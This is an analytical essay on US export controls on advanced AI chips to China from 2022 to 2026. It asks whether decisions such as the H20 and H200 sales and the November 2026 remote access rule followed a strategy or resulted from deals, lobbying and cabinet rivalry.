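Defenders of wider sales blame the export controls for Beijing's resistance. Castro (2026), in *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America*, writes that Chinese AI companies relied overwhelmingly on American technology five years earlier, and that the controls persuaded them and their government to build a replacement. He argues that no company can base a billion-dollar business on parts that the next regulation may make unavailable. Huawei gained most, as its executives have acknowledged. Daniel Castro is president of ITIF, a think tank whose supporters include corporations, foundations and individuals. American chip companies would profit from the policy he recommends, whether or not they fund ITIF.

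His argument compares China before and after the controls, but that comparison cannot separate their effect from that of Beijing's own plans. Bresnick points out that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a vulnerability more than ten years ago and have spent heavily on them since. Castro also admits that Chinese agencies often oppose a return to American suppliers even when Washington loosens its rules. Loosening the rules further may therefore not win the market back.

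Bresnick thinks Beijing wants American chips now and its own chip industry later. It recently told data centre operators to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese producers, and told chip factories to buy half of their tools at home. He thinks strict controls would now add little to Beijing's determination to build that industry, because it already knows that Washington could cut off supplies at any time, but that they would slow Chinese AI. He concedes that smuggling is widespread and that some military uses, such as recognising objects in images, do not need the best chips.

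Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute supports the H200 decision but undermines the usual reason for it, which is that sales keep China dependent on American chips. He argues in The Washington Times (2026) that using AI across an economy depends less on the best processor than on electricity, data centres and large numbers of adequate chips. He also says Chinese companies have learned from repeated rounds of controls that American supply can disappear abruptly. If so, banning and then unbanning the H20 damaged Nvidia's position in a way that another licence could not repair. Beijing avoids dependence because Washington could use it as leverage.

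ITIF seems to be right about Chinese companies, which keep trying to buy Nvidia's chips. But Bresnick also seems to be right that the Chinese government tightened its restrictions on purchases as Washington loosened its own, and his point matters more because the government decides what enters the country. The 2022 controls may have hastened China's efforts at the start, but selling H200s in 2026 would not reverse that.

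### Which aim comes first

Selling older chips can serve both market share and the truce, so H200 sales don't show which of them officials rank higher. The decision on chip design software shows that they put the truce first. Chinese companies need this software to design rivals to Nvidia's chips, so an administration concerned mainly with Huawei's growth would have kept the restriction on it. Instead, the administration lifted the restriction when magnet shipments from China resumed. The reported pause on new export controls is further evidence, because the AI Action Plan had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment, which would have limited Huawei's output.

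The administration's decisions from late 2025 can be read as following a rough order of priorities: keep the truce, sell older chips where possible, and withhold the newest. This ranking explains a surprising number of decisions, but not the three restrictions of 2025, which BIS introduced while rare earths and trade were already in dispute. Officials may have created them for use in bargaining, but there is no good evidence that anyone planned to trade them away, and an administration that valued calm above everything would be unlikely to have started with them. The ranking also doesn't easily explain why BIS tightened the rules again in November 2026.

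Lutnick's two reasons for selling the H20 are also hard to reconcile. If the sale keeps China dependent on American chips, Washington should want it with or without magnets, but a sale offered in return for magnets is a concession. The two reasons could both hold if Beijing valued computing power today more than independence later, but Lutnick explained the plan to keep China dependent on television, and Beijing restricted the purchases. Even ITIF, which favours the sales, wrote before the H200 decision that it was unclear whether the administration wanted bargaining power, revenue or a lasting lead. It complained that the administration had not decided what to restrict, or how tightly.

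## The view that deals, lobbying and internal rivalry decide

Keeping the truce, selling older chips and withholding the newest may look like an order of priorities only in hindsight. On the least flattering view, each decision depended on who was bargaining, what they could offer and who could block them, so officials could have arrived at the current rules without a strategy.

### One chooser or many

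Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) examines why the United States blockaded Cuba in 1962 after discovering Soviet missiles there. Allison thought the usual explanation, which treats the government as one person choosing the best way to reach a goal, left out most of what happens inside a government. Large organisations follow their own routines, which limits what a President can order them to do. Senior officials also see different sides of a problem and bargain with one another, and the result may be something none of them would have chosen alone.

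The conditions on H200 sales give each camp something, so they look like the product of such a bargain, but one President who cared a little about every aim could have written the same conditions. This is a general difficulty with Allison's approach, because the outcome alone rarely shows whether one person chose it or several people bargained over it. Later critics thought the approach needed substantial reworking.

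Hugo Meijer (2016), in *Trading with the enemy*, examined how earlier US officials balanced security against trade with China. In a related paper drawing on 170 interviews, he found that after the Cold War the United States lost much of its power to stop defence-related technology from reaching China, and that a growing number of people in Washington then reconsidered what the controls were worth. He describes a "Control Hawks" coalition that wanted to keep tight restrictions and a rival "Run Faster" coalition that wanted to control only the few technologies that mattered most. The second group thought the country would stay ahead by innovating more quickly, partly with money from exports.

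The Run Faster coalition would have recognized Lutnick's hope of staying one step ahead while selling to China, and the Control Hawks would have recognized Feith's testimony. Both coalitions had a theory of how to protect American security, so a win for either could have given the government a strategy. Meijer's account shows that strategies have to win political fights, which is a weaker claim than that politics replaces strategy.

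### Deals as the purpose

Bauerle Danzman argues that Trump's second administration is auctioning access to American technology instead of debating whether selling chips slows China's own chip industry or helps its AI developers. She accepts that people can reasonably disagree on that question.

She takes her explanation from the political scientists Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, who wrote about Trump's foreign policy in *Foreign Affairs*. They argue that enriching insiders is the main purpose of the private business arrangements around a diplomatic agreement, and that these deals are the strategy, though news reports usually treat them as side payments. They use the term "transactional bundling" for combining diplomatic concessions, promises of investment and private benefits for the President's circle in one large package that outsiders find hard to separate into its parts.

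Cooley and Nexon's theory differs from Allison's and in one respect is nearly the opposite. If Cooley and Nexon are right, the people at the top consistently pursue private gain, so the government does act rather like a single decision-maker. A quarrel between two cabinet members supports Allison's theory but adds little support for theirs, which requires evidence that private benefits shaped public decisions.

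### A price for a licence

According to Bauerle Danzman, in the summer of 2025 Trump first asked for 20 per cent of the revenue from chip sales to China and settled for 15 per cent after negotiating with Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive. In December the share for the H200 was 25 per cent.

A security calculation is unlikely to have produced these numbers. A payment to the US government does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China, and there is no security reason to charge for a safe one. Officials probably bargained over the price, although they could still have had a strategic reason for allowing the sale.

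Revenue seems too small to have been the main reason. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales for the October quarter, and 25% of that is $600 million, about what the federal government takes in every hour on annual revenue of more than $5 trillion.

The payments may also be illegal. The Constitution forbids any tax or duty on goods exported from any state, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application. Defenders of the 15 per cent share could call it voluntary, though a company that cannot sell without paying has little choice. They could also point out that chips shipped straight from a factory in Taiwan are not exported from any American state.

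For the H200, the administration charges an import duty when the chips enter the United States for testing. The Constitution allows import duties, so this looks easier to defend in court than a share of revenue. But the chips then leave for China from an American state, and a court might ask whether a duty on goods imported only to be re-exported is really a tax on exports. Nvidia and AMD have the clearest grounds to sue but little reason to, since they want the sales. The change from a revenue share to a duty suggests that the administration made the deal first and looked for a legal form afterwards.

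Bargaining over export controls extends beyond Nvidia. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* describes a wider shift from narrow controls, mostly agreed with other countries, to controls that governments impose alone and even negotiate in trade deals.

### Chips for the Emirates

Bauerle Danzman's most serious example concerns the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, brokered an agreement to lift restrictions on advanced AI chips for an Emirati technology company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the country's national security adviser. The Biden administration had required the company to remove its Huawei hardware and accept strict security conditions. Around the same time MGX, an investment firm that Tahnoon also chairs, bought $2 billion of stablecoin from World Liberty Financial. World Liberty's co-founders include Trump, his three sons,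 Witkoff and Witkoff's two sons.

A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a fixed sum, usually one dollar. The issuer can invest the buyers' money until they redeem their tokens, and keep the interest. At an assumed interest rate of 4 per cent, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

The Emirates gained access to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Saudi Arabia got a similar deal as part of a $600 billion investment package. Commerce officials later cited the Gulf agreements as a template when they asked South Korea, a close ally, to invest in American data centres in return for chips.

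These facts show a conflict of interest, because people negotiating for the United States had a business that was taking money from the other side. They do not show that the purchase was a condition of the chip agreement, and Bauerle Danzman offers no direct evidence that it was. The administration also had a strategic reason to sell. Its AI Action Plan, published two months later, recommended exporting American chips to friendly countries before rivals could supply them. That reason would explain the chip agreement, and perhaps the Saudi agreement too, even if the stablecoin had played no part.

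### Lobbyists and absent officials

Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose nearly sevenfold between 2024 and 2025, according to Bauerle Danzman. Total lobbying spending reached a record $5.08 billion in the first year of Trump's second term. She thinks the move to case-by-case review strengthened the incentive to lobby, because a company that must negotiate each sale may gain more from an extra dollar of lobbying than from an extra dollar of research.

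The increase in lobbying is weak evidence that lobbying decided anything, because the policy could have caused the lobbying. BIS cut off Nvidia's H20 sales in April 2025, and almost any company would have hired more lobbyists after losing a market worth billions. Nvidia also failed to get permission to sell a version of Blackwell, which it wanted more than the H200.

Huang's personal access to Trump probably mattered more than Nvidia's hired lobbyists. In *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*, a report for the news site Axios, Caputo and Curi (2026) write that Huang had largely persuaded Trump and Lutnick that selling China weaker chips would keep it dependent and so help national security. If Trump believed this, he had a strategic reason for his decision, even though it came from Huang, who stood to profit. Huang's access would then have changed the strategy without replacing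 it. An official could guard against such influence by asking someone with no stake in Nvidia to check Huang's argument.

Bauerle Danzman worries that few such people are left. In January 2026 the administration pushed out the head of the BIS office that protects American supply chains from foreign technology. Other important BIS staff left or moved to different jobs, and the Commerce Department dropped planned restrictions on Chinese drones. She argues that this was deliberate, because the President cannot easily trade away a security commitment once BIS has written it into a formal rule, and officials who know the rule well make that harder still.

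The departures made it harder to carry out a detailed strategy, but they are weaker evidence of motive. The office mainly deals with Chinese products entering the United States, such as software for cars, so its troubles are only indirect evidence about controls on chip exports to China. An administration that put the truce first could also have dropped the drone restrictions to avoid annoying Beijing.

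### Pressure to approve the H200

In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had pressed his staff in the preceding months to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people with knowledge of the matter. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that two of the three said Kessler sometimes told staff to approve exports despite objections from other departments.

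The same week, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published details of the about 879,000 chips that BIS had licensed by May. They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The Pentagon has identified all three companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

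BIS and the companies responded to the committee's figures, but not to The Information's account of Kessler. A BIS spokesperson said the agency was following its January rule, which imposes significant extra security requirements on applicants, and had told Congress about rejections as well as approvals. Nvidia said its limited shipments were legal and authorised, and that the review had taken more than six months and come with strict conditions. AMD said it complied with export control laws.

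BIS had approved only about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million chips the companies had asked to sell, which suggests it was not giving Nvidia whatever it wanted. But the committee's count ends in May, and The Information's sources described pressure in the months before November, so the figures cannot show how BIS behaved after May.

Overruling other departments is not irregular in itself, since the licensing procedure allows it and lets those departments appeal. Kessler could also say that the President had settled the question in December 2025 and that slow staff were obstructing the President's policy. On that reading, Kessler was pressing staff to carry out a presidential decision. The pressure would look much worse if the objecting departments had shown that particular buyers failed the conditions in the January rule and Kessler had told staff to approve the sales anyway.

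### Bessent against Lutnick

The clearest case of rivalry concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that BIS listed in late November. US authorities were investigating it on suspicion of diverting Nvidia chips to China, which it denies doing. *Inside Bessent's Situation Room confrontation with Lutnick over China chip security* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) cites sources who say White House and intelligence officials had pressed the Commerce Department to act since the autumn of 2025. By this account, Trump approved action in May, in August and again on 5 November 2026.

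On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. The secretaries of state and defence and the trade representative sided with Bessent. The group then went to the Oval Office, where Lutnick warned that the controls would start a trade war with China. The others replied that China was already doing what he feared, and Trump told them to go ahead. Outside the room, according to Caputo and Curi, Lutnick offered to "develop some options and come back".

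Kristen Eichamer, a Commerce Department spokesperson, denied that the two men had the reported conversation in the Situation Room and did not immediately comment on the other allegations. All accounts of these meetings come from unnamed sources, some of whom plainly wanted Lutnick to lose.

Bessent then confirmed the dispute on the record, telling CNBC on 13 November that the Treasury, Defense and State departments and the trade representative had for months supported listing Megaspeed, but that "Commerce has the pen", according to AFP's *Bessent blames Lutnick’s Commerce Department for delay in curbing Nvidia chip flow* (2026). Catalini and Rugaber, in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split*, called his remarks an unusually public rebuke of a fellow cabinet member. Bessent and Lutnick had both wanted to be treasury secretary, and they had clashed over trade policy since Trump chose Bessent.

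A White House official told Axios that Trump had "complete confidence" in Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*). On the same day, Reuters reported that officials were discussing his removal (*White House weighs Commerce Secretary Lutnick’s ouster amid Nvidia export concerns*, 2026).

Bessent also said that Trump had made it very clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". Taken literally, this contradicts Trump's policy, because the H200 is better than the H100 and Trump had approved it eleven months earlier. Bessent may have meant the whole generation that includes both chips. But if a cabinet member involved in the policy described the limit this loosely on television, officials probably had not agreed on a precise one.

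A week later, on 20 November, he said that "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further limits. He and Lutnick therefore seem to have agreed about selling the H200, but they disagreed about how hard to pursue a company suspected of getting better chips to China. Lutnick's stated reason for holding back was the truce, so even this quarrel was partly about which aim came first.

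Rivalry explains the date of the November tightening better than its content. Officials had received an intelligence memo about Megaspeed in May, according to Axios, but Commerce did not list the company until late November. In between, Huang resigned after reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom US intelligence reportedly suspected of spying for China, which China denies. Members of both parties were asking what Lutnick had done. BIS then issued the remote access rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia expecting to meet Xi (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). That timing suggests the administration was not putting the truce first.

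The idea behind the rule predated the scandal. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, had introduced a bill on remote access in 2025, and the House had passed it. The scandal seems to have helped people who already wanted the restriction to get it.

### When bargaining overrides an aim

Companies lobby and departments compete even when a government has a clear strategy. Raimondo and Sullivan described the controls differently while the Biden administration was tightening them. Evidence that Huang met Trump, or that Bessent dislikes Lutnick, therefore does not show that nobody had a plan.

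Dealmaking may also be a deliberate choice. Trump could believe that he gets more from China and Nvidia by treating every restriction except the one on Blackwell as negotiable. That approach would still not be an overarching strategy, because an official reviewing an H200 application could not use it to work out which threat matters most or what result would count as success.

To show that bargaining overrode an agreed aim, one would need evidence that officials had already settled on the aim, that a later decision went against it, and that they had no new information or strategic reason for the change.

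| Case | A strategic explanation | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments on H20 and H200 sales | Trump thought the sales were safe and charged for them | Security officials had judged the chips too dangerous until the companies agreed to pay |
| Chips for the Emirates | Friendly countries should use American chips | Messages or testimony that made the stablecoin purchase a condition |
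| Pressure on BIS staff | Kessler was carrying out the January rule | BIS approved buyers that it knew did not meet the rule's conditions |
| Delay over Megaspeed | Lutnick was protecting the truce | Trump had heard that argument and rejected it, and Commerce still did not act |

Megaspeed comes closest to meeting the standard. If the Axios sources are right, Trump heard Lutnick's warning about a trade war on 5 November and decided against him, and Commerce took another 18 days to list the company. That delay could be ordinary paperwork. The six months after May matter more, but the sources' account allows another explanation for them. One source said Lutnick had earlier met Trump alone to change his mind about the limits. If Lutnick succeeded, Commerce was following the President's latest wish and there was no settled aim to override. Lutnick now faces questions from the Senate, according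 to Associated Press' *Nvidia chip sales to China put commerce secretary under Senate scrutiny* (2026). The most useful question would be what Trump told him to do in May and whether Trump ever withdrew that instruction.

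## Whether the decisions follow the strategy documents

Lutnick's answers to the Senate may take months and settle little. Meanwhile, anyone can compare the dates and wording of the government's strategies with its chip decisions. If the strategies guided the decisions, someone who had read the documents should have been able to predict at least some of those decisions.

### What each view leads one to expect

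If the strategy was to keep the largest possible lead over China, officials should have stated that aim around the time of the first controls. Each later rule should have closed one of China's routes to computing power soon after officials learned of it, regardless of trade talks. This view applies only to the Biden years, so its supporters expect the pattern to break after January 2025.

If officials never agreed on a goal, their strategy documents should be broad enough to justify either selling a chip or withholding it, and different officials should give different reasons for the same rule. Almost any inconsistent record fits this view, so it may be too easy to confirm. If outsiders could regularly predict decisions from the documents, that would be evidence against it.

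If the strategy since 2025 has been to sell older chips and keep the truce, we should expect BIS to loosen its rules when Beijing has something to offer and to avoid new restrictions just before a summit. If deals, lobbying and rivalry drive the decisions instead, we should expect rule changes to follow meetings, payments and scandals, and the strategy documents to have little effect on them.

| View | Order of documents and decisions | Content | What triggers a change |
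|---|---|---|---|
| Largest lead (Biden years) | Officials state the aim before or alongside the controls | Each rule closes another route to computing power | A workaround or a technical advance |
| No agreed goal | No regular order | Documents can justify either choice | Varies |
| Sales and truce (since 2025) | Officials state the aim before or alongside the sales | Older chips allowed, newest withheld | An offer or a threat from Beijing |
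| Deals and rivalry | Documents come afterwards or play no part | Terms reflect who was bargaining | A meeting, a payment, a scandal or a change of personnel |

### Documents and decisions side by side

| Statement of aims | Chip decision | Which came first | Could a reader have predicted the decision? | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan's speech, 16 September 2022 | First AI chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Speech, by 21 days | Yes | Largest lead |
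| National Security Strategy, 12 October 2022 | First AI chip rule, 7 October 2022 | Decision, by 5 days | Only that controls would become stronger | Largest lead, less clearly |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Nvidia announces coming H20 licences, 14 July 2025 | Decision, by 9 days | No | Sales and truce, or deals |
| National Security Strategy, 4 December 2025 | Trump allows H200 sales, 8 December 2025 | Document, by 4 days | No, the text supports either choice | No agreed goal, or sales and truce |
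| National Security Strategy, 4 December 2025 | Remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | Document, by more than 11 months | Partly | Largest lead in content, rivalry in timing |

Several of these gaps are only days long, but gaps that short would be fairly common even if the timing were random. The government made 12 of its main changes to the controls in the 396 days between January 2025 and January 2026. If those changes had fallen at random, a document published on any given day would have had an average of 12 × 19 / 396, or 0.58, changes within nine days of it (a 19-day window). The chance of at least one would have been 1 − e^(−0.58), or about 44 per cent. For a gap of four days or less, the chance would have been about 24 per cent.

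Changes were much rarer under Biden, with four between October 2022 and December 2024. A document published on a random day in that period would have had about a 5 per cent chance of coming within five days of a change. The timing in October 2022 is therefore much better evidence of a connection than the timing in July or December 2025.

### The Biden years

The ban on Nvidia's best chips fits Sullivan's call for the largest possible lead in processors, but it came before his speech. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the first restrictions on Nvidia and AMD became public on 1 September 2022, two weeks before the speech, and drew weeks of criticism. Sullivan was explaining a policy that his colleagues had begun to carry out, and he may also have been answering its critics.

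This only slightly weakens the view that the strategy was to keep the largest possible lead. Officials can share an understanding long before anyone announces it, and McGuire dates his colleagues' bet on computing power to 2021 and 2022. BIS is also unlikely to have drafted the whole October rule in the three weeks after the speech. But the speech is better evidence of what officials already thought than of any effect it had on their decisions.

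The National Security Strategy presents the same problem. BIS released the October rule before the strategy was published, though JD Supra's *Export Controls on Chips to China* sensibly uses the strategy to explain the rule to exporters. A strategy published later can still reflect an earlier decision. National Security Council staff, who usually compile the strategy, had also worked on the controls. They could have written a settled policy into the draft, or followed the draft for months before the President signed it. The publication dates don't show which happened.

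The later Biden rules are a better test because no new National Security Strategy explains them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* argues that BIS had underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. The paper also argues that BIS had relied too heavily on the speed at which chips exchange data, although manufacturers could understate that speed or sell chips that buyers could adjust later. In September 2023, Huawei released a phone with a processor that SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process, although American controls were supposed to hold China at the less advanced 14 or 16 nanometres. BIS tightened its chip and equipment rules the following month.

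CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls* found the December 2024 changes broadly consistent with the reasons behind the 2022 and 2023 rules. Officials pursuing the largest possible lead would be expected to act this way, tightening the rules when a workaround appeared but keeping their purpose. The main exception is the H20, which the changes left unrestricted.

### The 2025 reversals

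The clearest mismatch is with the AI Action Plan, whose passage on denying advanced computing power to adversaries came out just after Nvidia announced the H20 licences. Trump had ordered the plan in January 2025, so the passage may predate the reversal. Nobody then changed the passage or explained why the H20 was an exception.

The administration plausibly no longer considered the H20 advanced, as Lutnick implied when he described it as America's fourth-best chip, but a reader could not have learned this from the plan. Either trade bargaining or lobbying could equally have triggered the decision, since Lutnick linked the sales to magnets and Huang had just made his case to Trump.

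In December 2025 the strategy document came before the decision to allow H200 sales to China, but its undefined phrase about "non-sensitive" trade would have been just as consistent with refusing them. The people drafting the strategy may also have known that a decision on the H200 was coming and chosen wording that allowed either outcome.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited case-by-case review to chips that were already on sale in the United States when it published the new policy. To keep China a fixed distance behind, the government would have to make newer chips eligible as American customers moved on to better ones. BIS could amend the policy each time, but as written it looks more like a decision about the H200 than a long-term plan for keeping Chinese customers.

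### The November 2026 rule

In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. But those subsidiaries could rent the same chips from a data centre in a country such as Malaysia.

The rule that BIS filed on 16 November (RIN 0694-AK50) requires exporters to get a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre, in any country, that supplies a significant amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under an American arms embargo. Exporters must check who owns their customers. A data centre that takes on such clients later also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips legally.

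Morrison Foerster points out that an operator cannot stay below the threshold of about 760 H100s by dividing a Chinese customer's work between linked data centres, because BIS adds together sites that share work over a network as if they were one.

The rule took effect when it was published on 19 November. Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

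BIS also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it saw a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there would divert them. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS warned that governments tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

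A third change concerns factories that make or package chips for other firms. They must presume that some advanced chips are restricted unless they can show otherwise, and BIS reduced the ways designers from certain countries can help them do so. Finally, BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including most of its licence exceptions and its control on model weights. BIS thus used one document to end a worldwide licensing system and impose a much narrower one on five countries.

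The stated purpose is close to that of the Biden rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the restrictions would make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced AI models, which could support military and intelligence work. It called the new control "a logical extension of existing controls".

Some of the details are hard to reconcile with seeking the largest possible lead. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online retailers and social media companies, because it did not think they posed the same security threat. An official worried about China's AI industry as a whole would have wanted to restrict them too. BIS also chose case-by-case review, so on paper an application to put Blackwell chips in a Malaysian data centre for a Chinese client now gets a more lenient review than an application to ship the same chips to China,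 which faces a presumption of denial.

The control also applies only when chips leave the United States, move between foreign countries, or change hands or end use abroad, so a Chinese company renting computing power from a data centre inside the United States appears to fall outside it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that Lawler's bill would let BIS regulate remote access through cloud services directly. Tang and Tran say the bill is meant to cover some foreign use of computers hosted in the United States. The House passed it on 12 January 2026, three days before BIS published its looser policy on the H200.

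### The Megaspeed inquiry

Officials had been concerned about Megaspeed, which supplies computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia, long before they wrote the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) summarises the account that the Commerce and Justice departments gave in a joint statement on 16 November:

- 2024: Commerce opened an investigation into possible export control violations.
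- May 2025: Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed.
- June 2025: Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and Commerce agents and Singapore police carried out on-site checks.
- Later: the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore's government confirmed that it had also investigated the company for possible false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion. At $30,000 a chip, that would buy 400,000 chips, or fewer if the money also paid for complete servers. The reports suggest only that some of the chips may have gone to China.

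Commerce's handling of the case is in dispute. *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) summarises a New York Times report in which unnamed officials said that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the investigators in August 2025 and claimed to have permission from Kessler, the head of BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". By 1 December 2026 there were no public charges or court filings.

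House Democrats wrote to Lutnick on 19 November to ask how much influence Nvidia had over the investigation, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026). Open Magazine's *Nvidia under fire* (2026) reported that by early December, lawmakers had questioned both Huang and the general counsel and raised concerns about discrepancies in their testimony.

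If Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China without a licence, as suspected, it broke rules that had been in force for years, and BIS needed better enforcement more than a new rule. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was largely legal until BIS restricted it in November. The five-country requirement is more closely connected to the suspicions about Megaspeed because it lets BIS examine many chip sales to Singapore and Malaysia before the chips leave.

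The inquiry also makes it hard to attribute the rule's timing to a new discovery, because Commerce had suspected Megaspeed since 2024. Biden's officials closed the H800 gap in less time than passed between that suspicion and the rule.

### A summit on the day the rule took effect

On 19 November, as the rule took effect, Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes the meeting, their third that year, as warm. At their earlier meetings, in Beijing in May and Washington in September, they had agreed to improve communication about the risks of AI and to extend the truce to 10 January 2027.

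According to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), Beijing's official account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chip controls, rare earths or the truce. Analysts expected the two leaders to leave a further extension until the G20 summit in Miami in December. A former Chinese foreign ministry official called the American moves noises, which Beijing regarded as "a natural part of the relationship".

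An administration that prioritized the truce could have waited a week to issue the rule. Trump suggested that Lutnick had delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it."

But the administration did not abandon the truce. On 9 November BIS had extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the day the truce was due to end, so it kept the concession it had made to Beijing. That exchange had not covered remote access. Officials may have judged that the truce would survive a rule aimed at data centres in other countries, and in the short run it did. But Beijing has threatened to retaliate against such restrictions, and it could still do so after the Miami meeting.

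### Strategy, scandal or both

Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. The timing fits that description, and Bessent's department, the Treasury, helped write the rule.

The idea for the rule did not come from the scandal, though. By late August 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China’s Remote Access* had reported that officials were working on one. The law firm Wiley Rein's client alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), called the rule "long-awaited." Morrison Foerster, however, wrote that companies had generally expected only some of the changes.

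The most likely explanation is therefore a combination of the two. The main idea came from a concern about cloud access that members of Congress and some officials had held for at least a year, and the scandal helped those officials overcome resistance from Commerce. The scandal may also explain why Singapore and Malaysia were included, but it does not explain why Brazil was.

Whether the older concern amounted to a strategy is a separate question. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend since October 2022, in which BIS has expanded its controls "in fits and starts" to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. That description fits the Biden years and November 2026 well, but it treats the H20 and H200 decisions as interruptions, even though they could add more computing power to China than many of the gaps BIS has closed. Early in the year, Tang and Tran noted the tension between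 the H200 policy, which gives China chips it would not otherwise have, and a remote access rule, which takes computing power away.

Both could be part of one plan. Washington might let China buy older chips, subject to inspections and a 25 per cent duty, and stop Chinese companies from avoiding those terms by renting better chips in Malaysia. The November rule would then help to sell H200s. But BIS did not give this reason when it announced the rule, and the explanation would be more plausible if BIS had acted in January, when it set the terms for the H200. The rule came ten months later, when Lutnick, the official most closely identified with the sales, had lost much of his influence.

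### Counting licences

Licensing figures could test the four views more directly than documents, because officials put some aims ahead of others whenever they approve or refuse a license. By May 2026, BIS had approved about a quarter of the chips that companies had asked to sell to China under the new policy. An official seeking the largest lead would have approved almost none, and one who cared only about market share would have approved nearly all. The actual share suggests a compromise, or a backlog if BIS had not yet decided many of the applications.

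An approval rate can also mislead because companies seldom spend months preparing an application they expect BIS to refuse. A strict policy can therefore produce a high approval rate on a small number of requests. The earlier $100 billion in licences for suppliers of Huawei and SMIC covers many kinds of goods, so comparing the two totals cannot show a trend.

### How far the comparison can go

The comparison covers only four episodes, in October 2022, July 2025, December 2025 and November 2026. A view with even odds of fitting each episode by luck would fit at least three of the four about 31 per cent of the time. The last three also took place under the same President, so they are not really independent. The comparison leaves out episodes that did not fall close to a published strategy, such as the H20 restriction of April 2025, which the administration reversed within three months.

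Decisions that look arbitrary from outside might closely follow the classified National Security Strategy. But a stable secret ranking of priorities would still have to account for why the administration restricted the H20 in April and released it in July.

Published reasons are weaker evidence than dates because officials write them after deciding what to do, in terms that fit the 2018 Act. BIS cited national security both when it loosened the H200 policy in January 2026 and when it restricted remote access in November.

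The August 2026 drafts of the remote access rule would be more useful than another strategy document. If officials had already chosen the same threshold and five countries, the scandal changed little except the date. If the drafts were much weaker, the scandal and the struggle between Bessent and Lutnick determined much of the policy itself.

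## What happens to controls when the aim is unsettled

While policymakers in Washington argued over the remote access rule, others had to act without knowing the outcome. Dutch toolmakers had to decide what to sell to China, licensing officers had to choose which applications to check most carefully, and Chinese companies had to decide how much to buy before the rules changed again.

Critics say that failing to rank the aims of the controls has let Chinese buyers stockpile, produced measures that undercut each other, left equipment licences with too little scrutiny, made allies reluctant to cooperate and stopped companies from planning. The evidence that this damage happened is usually stronger than the evidence that unsettled aims caused it. The Biden years offer a rough comparison because Sullivan's staff had a fairly clear aim, so a problem that was just as bad then probably has some other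 cause.

### Buying between restrictions

A buyer who expects a restriction will buy early, and a government that keeps changing its policy gives buyers several chances to do so. Chipmaking machines are better to stockpile than chips because a chip falls behind the most advanced ones within a few years, while a lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, can keep making chips for much longer.

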